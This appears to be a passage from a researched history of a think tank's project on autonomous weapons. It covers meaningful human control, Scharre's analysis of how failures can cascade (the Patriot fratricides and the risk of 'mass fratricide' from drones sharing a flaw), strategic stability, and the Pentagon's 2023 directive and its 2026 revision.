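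Horowitz and Scharre agreed much more with Article 36. They adopted its standard of "adequate" information and its demand for a deliberate act, and they treated accountability as a result of the two. They added testing and training, which the Pentagon's directive already required. They did not adopt Article 36's position on how often a person has to decide, which was that humans should control each individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several targets, but it held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings. Horowitz and Scharre listed this as an open issue and asked why control should apply at that level rather than, say, to the rules of engagement.

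Suppose a commander sends an armed drone over an empty desert for a day to destroy every enemy radar it finds. The commander has made a conscious decision, has good reason to expect lawful attacks, and is using a tested weapon, so all three of the paper's components of meaningful human control are present. Article 36, the group that coined the term, would probably say that human control had ended at about the second radar. The paper makes the term clearer but does not address this likely objection.

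Horowitz and Scharre also declined to choose between two views of the legal role of meaningful human control. Some people see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with the existing laws of war. Others see it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that could obey every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Some in the second group add that this requirement has always been implicit, but did not need to be stated while humans directly controlled all use of force.

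In practice the paper is closer to the first view. Its second component uses existing law as the standard for what the operator must know, so a new legal requirement would add little. Scharre (2017) told the CCW that the choice between words like "meaningful", "appropriate" and "necessary" mattered less than what states meant by them.

### Why one failure can become many

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the project's longest paper of these years, Scharre (2016) asked what would happen when an autonomous weapon failed, compared with a similar weapon that waited for a person's approval. He set law and ethics aside by assuming that the autonomous weapon would work properly and lawfully most of the time.

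He expected failures because complex machines contain more faults than anyone can find. Software typically has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes brought that down to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the best rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Testers also cannot try every situation. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line on their way to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down.

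Many accidents have no single cause of this kind. Scharre borrowed the theory of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are bound to have accidents eventually because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and because one failure sets off the next before people can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left an emergency valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

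In war, an enemy is also looking for such weaknesses and may hack the weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behavior.

Scharre's main military case is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, as it had in many exercises, and the operator trusted the machine and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. On 2 April another battery falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" while it was in automatic mode, which amounted to an order to fire, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

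The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements in that war, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. Measured by errors per encounter with friendly aircraft, the system was very reliable. Sixty batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Defense Science Board task force put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. Scharre used this to show how a good safety record can mislead. Officials might think a weapon safe if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in each encounter, but over a million encounters it would do so about a hundred times.

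He argued that people had kept the Patriot's failures from spreading. Crews put their systems on standby after the first incident, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept making the same mistake. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

The case gives less support to human approval of each shot. Scharre writes at one point that humans were in the loop in both incidents, but by his own account the operator approved the mistake in the first, and the battery was in automatic mode in the second. The ability to stop before the next attack did work.

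That ability is central to his argument about damage. The harm a failing weapon can do depends on its warhead, ammunition, range, and speed of attack, and on how long people take to stop it. One of Scharre's examples is an imaginary drone that hunts radars and can fire several missiles before it returns to base. To use invented numbers, suppose the drone carries six missiles, begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, and hits one immediately and another every ten minutes. Suppose also that the military has twenty of these drones in the air, all running the same software and failing in the same way.

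| Time before people stop the drones | Friendly radars hit by one drone | Friendly radars hit by twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 20 |
| 25 minutes | 3 | 60 |
| 45 minutes | 5 | 100 |
| Nobody can stop them | 6 | 120 |

If the drone needed an operator's approval before each shot, the operator might wrongly approve the first but could refuse the rest on learning what the first had hit. A malfunctioning Harpy would destroy at most one wrong radar, because it carries one warhead and is destroyed in the attack. The last column matters most to Scharre. He had raised the danger of a shared flaw after the Chatham House conference, and he now called the possible result "mass fratricide".

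He therefore recommended that militaries keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow. He thought a controller in a nearby vehicle could often authorise attacks even under jamming. His model was the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases. Its software automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person checks each target and authorises the shot. He suggested that limited self-defence might be justified for drones that lose contact altogether, but he doubted that they needed to attack autonomously. He saw little military use for autonomous weapons aimed at people. He wanted more states to publish their policies and agree on common norms, but he did not call for a ban.

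The US Navy's submarine record counts against the claim that accidents are inevitable. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by the time an admiral testified about the programme in 2003, it had never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre replied that no one could impose such discipline on every autonomous weapon in every country. That is plausible, but it means the danger depends partly on who owns the weapon.

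His remedy is also less useful when decisions must be made quickly. He pointed to chess, where a human and a computer together had beaten either one alone, but admitted in a footnote that the human adds nothing when each move must be made within 30 to 60 seconds. Defence against a barrage of missiles is more like this faster form of chess.

The report attracted more notice than a think tank's safety study usually does. Markoff (2016) covered it for the *New York Times* in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a copy on its website, although Scharre did not support the ban it sought. Campaigners had reason to like the report, because Scharre's safety concerns had led him to a position close to that of Article 36, which for other reasons wanted a human decision before each attack.

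### Geneva and strategic stability

The project had promised from the beginning to study strategic stability, the condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. The November 2014 primer covered it in a few sentences. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler 2015), a second primer written for the April meeting, gave it a section. It described the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs interacted and American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Stock exchanges afterwards adopted "circuit breakers" that halt trading, and the primer suggested that states might need human circuit breakers. It also noted that automated missile defences could improve stability by making an attack less tempting. It asked states to consider a working group on strategic stability.

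More than ninety states and fifteen non-governmental organisations attended the meeting, according to CNAS's *Postgame* (2015). Scharre spoke on the opening day, 13 April. His talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), gave three reasons why militaries might want autonomous weapons: speed, the loss of communications with unmanned vehicles, and fear that others would build them first. He warned of a "flash war" that nobody intended. He also said that autonomous weapons in space and the deep sea, where there are few civilians, might raise few humanitarian objections but could still frighten a nuclear rival.

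The 2016 risk report contains the project's most specific argument about stability. A Harpy cannot return after launch, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it is fully autonomous and finds a target that fits its instructions, it may attack even if the government that deployed it wants to wait. Scharre observed that the machine would then, in effect, have decided to start the war.

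The flash crash is weaker evidence because researchers and officials still disagreed about its cause, as Scharre acknowledged. He also had no case of two countries' autonomous weapons triggering each other. He ended the report by writing that strategic stability "deserves further consideration", but none of the project's papers from these years was devoted to it.

In April 2016, Scharre and Sayler (2016) published a briefing on autonomy and human control, with an infographic, and went to Geneva for the third CCW meeting. CNAS said that autonomous weapons raised "legal, ethical, and safety" questions.

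## How the project ended and what its directors did next

CNAS does not seem to have announced the end of the Ethical Autonomy Project, and its web page for the project still describes the work in the present tense. When and why the work stopped has to be inferred from a few pieces of dated evidence.

In both working papers of early 2015, Scharre and Horowitz promised a final report for late that year, but CNAS lists none on the project's page. Scharre's February 2016 report on operational risk probably took its place, since it came out soon after the promised date and was the project's most substantial paper. It would be an odd final report, though, because the project had set out to study legal, moral and strategic questions and Scharre wrote mainly about accidents.

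CNAS kept updating the project's web page after the two-year MacArthur grant had probably run out. In its description of the project, CNAS mentions that states agreed in 2016 to form a Group of Governmental Experts, a more formal successor to the CCW's early meetings. States made that decision in December, so CNAS must have revised the text then or later. CNAS also highlights three publications on the page: the 2015 introduction to autonomy, the risk report, and an article by Scharre about an open letter in which more than 100 heads of AI and robotics companies warned that others could turn their work into weapons. The letter dates from August 2017, so staff were still updating the page at that point, although adding a link is not new research.

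### The changes of 2017

FitzGerald was the first director to leave. On 24 March, *CNAS Senior Fellow Ben FitzGerald Named Professional Staff Member* (Urwitz, 2017) announced that he was joining the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee to work on acquisition policy and the defence industry. Neal Urwitz, who ran external relations for CNAS, named three of FitzGerald's projects, all about how the Pentagon develops and buys technology, but did not mention the Ethical Autonomy Project. FitzGerald's name was not on that project's main papers either, so it was probably a small part of his job. The omission is not evidence that the project had closed, because a farewell notice naturally focuses on work relevant to the new employer.

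Scharre succeeded FitzGerald as director of the Technology and National Security Program on 17 July. Until then he had directed the Future of Warfare Initiative, formerly the 20YY Warfare Initiative. According to *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017), the programme would now focus on artificial intelligence, autonomy, "cyber-physical systems" (machines in which software controls physical equipment) and other new technologies. Gregory Allen, who later compiled misreadings of the Pentagon directive while at CSIS, joined as an adjunct fellow.

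Eight days later, on 25 July, CNAS launched the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, with Scharre in charge and Allen involved. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) described plans to study how AI might change the character of conflict and shift power between countries. CNAS planned articles, reports and briefings, as well as an all-day conference that autumn. Neither July announcement mentions the Ethical Autonomy Project, although in the first Flournoy praised Scharre's research on robotics, autonomy and AI.

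The Ethical Autonomy Project had been a joint venture between FitzGerald's programme and Scharre's initiative. After July 2017, FitzGerald had left and Scharre ran the programme that covered the subject, so CNAS had little administrative reason to keep a separate project.

The project may have finished. Its directors had produced two working papers, primers for the Geneva delegates and a long report on risk, which is a respectable output for two years. The missing final report is evidence against this explanation. The present tense on the web page is very weak evidence against it, because think tanks often don't update old pages.

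The money may also have run out. The MacArthur Foundation's database shows no later grant to CNAS for this subject, and the last known project paper, the April 2016 briefing, appeared within the grant's two-year term. But the grant was too small to pay for most of the work, so CNAS could have continued without it. The end of the grant might explain why papers stopped appearing under the project's name, though Scharre kept working on autonomous weapons.

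The third possibility is that the wider AI programme absorbed the project. This fits the events of 2017 best, since Scharre led both and the new programme listed autonomy among its topics. Still, CNAS never called the AI initiative a successor, and more than a year passed between the project's last known paper and the initiative's launch. Most likely, the project's own work tapered off in 2016, around the time the grant ended, and Scharre took the subject into the larger programme the following year. It is less certain that the work tapered off in 2016, because that inference rests on the absence of later papers.

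### Scharre and Horowitz after the project

Scharre's book *Army of None* came out in 2018 and discussed many of the same subjects, including the Harpy, the Patriot accidents and the flash crash. He still did not endorse a general ban, but he treated a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, as one of several options for states. This fits the doubts he had expressed about such weapons since 2014.

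Scharre and Horowitz also kept working together. CNAS ran a task force on artificial intelligence and national security from 2018 to 2023, with Scharre as executive director and Horowitz as research director. In 2021, they published a CNAS report on AI and international stability, a subject the Ethical Autonomy papers had repeatedly raised but never treated at length. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on risks from AI, gave CNAS $116,744 for Scharre's work, slightly more than MacArthur's whole grant for the Ethical Autonomy Project.

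Scharre stayed at CNAS and rose to executive vice president and director of studies, the titles he held when he gave the interview *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, which CNAS posted in March 2026. Horowitz went into government, where he became the first director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office and, in 2022, took on updating Directive 3000.09. Two of the project's three directors have therefore led work on the directive, Scharre on the original and Horowitz on its replacement.

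### The 2023 directive

Before the rewrite, Horowitz said in an interview quoted by CSIS that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. When the Pentagon issued the new version on 25 January 2023, he told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The new version kept the requirement of appropriate human judgment and the exclusion of cyber weapons. Horowitz defended the exclusion in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), saying that other policies already governed such weapons.

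The main addition was an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from several Pentagon offices, which prepares cases for the senior officials who approve or reject a weapon. Horowitz called this "good governance" and stressed, as Breaking Defense reported, that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". The new version also commits the department to the ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2020 and sets out when a modified weapon needs senior approval.

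Horowitz's description understates one change to the exemptions. Under the 2012 directive, a human-supervised autonomous weapon could skip the senior review only if it defended a base or vehicle with people in it. The 2023 text, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces, also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, if they attack equipment and not people.

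In 2012, the designers of the Petrel, the imaginary patrol drone that hunts for missile boats, would have needed senior approval to add an automatic gun for shooting down missiles aimed at it, because nobody is on board. Since 2023, they would have needed only ordinary approval for the gun, as long as a person supervises it. The Petrel's search for boats would still require senior review. Horowitz was right that the senior officials and their standards were much the same, but fewer weapons now need their approval. The number exempt from senior review will grow as armed forces buy more crewless ships and aircraft.

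Scharre saw the clearer review procedure as the main gain. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed with Horowitz that the new version did not radically change the old one, but considered this a failing. It accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules for the development and use of such weapons, but still found the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems. The two sides judged the directive by different standards. A clearer review helps officials catch unreliable weapons, but it does not address the objection that even a reliable weapon should not choose which people to kill.

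It is hard to tell how the new review has worked. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed the old one, but officials became less forthcoming after the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the department was carrying out the reviews and the Pentagon's refusal to discuss particular weapons. According to AGORA, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. It must describe the weapon, give its reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last.

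### The 2026 revision

Early in 2026, the directive became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he had no problem with Anthropic's position but disliked the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean".

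On 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

Trump's instructions leave the drafters considerable freedom. He complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but he also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to respect the chain of command. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that attacks by itself while someone watches could meet that standard. The words "human judgment", which are central to the directive, do not appear in the memorandum. The Pentagon may still keep them, though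 the president did not tell it to.

Some Democrats in Congress feared that the revision would weaken the human role. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. A Pentagon official replied that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official was repeating an old misreading of the Pentagon's own policy, which Horowitz had published an article to correct in May 2025.

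Another American official took a different position during United Nations discussions of international standards. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports the official's argument that human judgment and control in war "are often flawed, even when legally compliant". The official was opposing a new international standard, not saying what the Pentagon would write, but the argument gives Gallego's worry some support.

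Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that his office had written the 2023 version of the directive to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He saw more to gain from Congress writing into law the central role of people in decisions about force. A directive is only department policy, which a later administration can rewrite, as Trump's was preparing to do. Scharre does not seem to have commented publicly on the revision; his March interview, about the dispute with Anthropic, came before Trump's order.

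Congress had already begun to draft such a law. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the 2023 review process a legal requirement. It would also require weapons that operators can supervise and stop, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. But the bill does not move towards a ban, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

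The House committee left more of the detail to the Pentagon. Its bill was broader in one respect, because it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive has so far covered weapons, not software that recommends targets to a commander.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, objected to the dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" in the Senate's draft, which they blamed on confusion about what autonomous weapons are. They argued that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on the technology and how people choose to use it, so lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.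 Horowitz and Scharre had made a similar case in 2015, when they split autonomy into three dimensions. But a law that requires a special review for only some weapons still needs a cutoff, which a scale of autonomy does not provide.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows how blurred the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has become. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly find targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in the field an operator has made the final decision on each attack. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the orders its crew follows.

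The directive's phrase "specific target group" is also ambiguous. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or are now choosing their own targets. Just Security wanted the Pentagon to settle such cases in the revision.

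The 90 days ended on 3 September. Duncan had reported on 21 August that the department was still working, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted in the final week that the deadline was about to pass. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline, in which case the version that Horowitz's office wrote in 2023 remains in force, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it.
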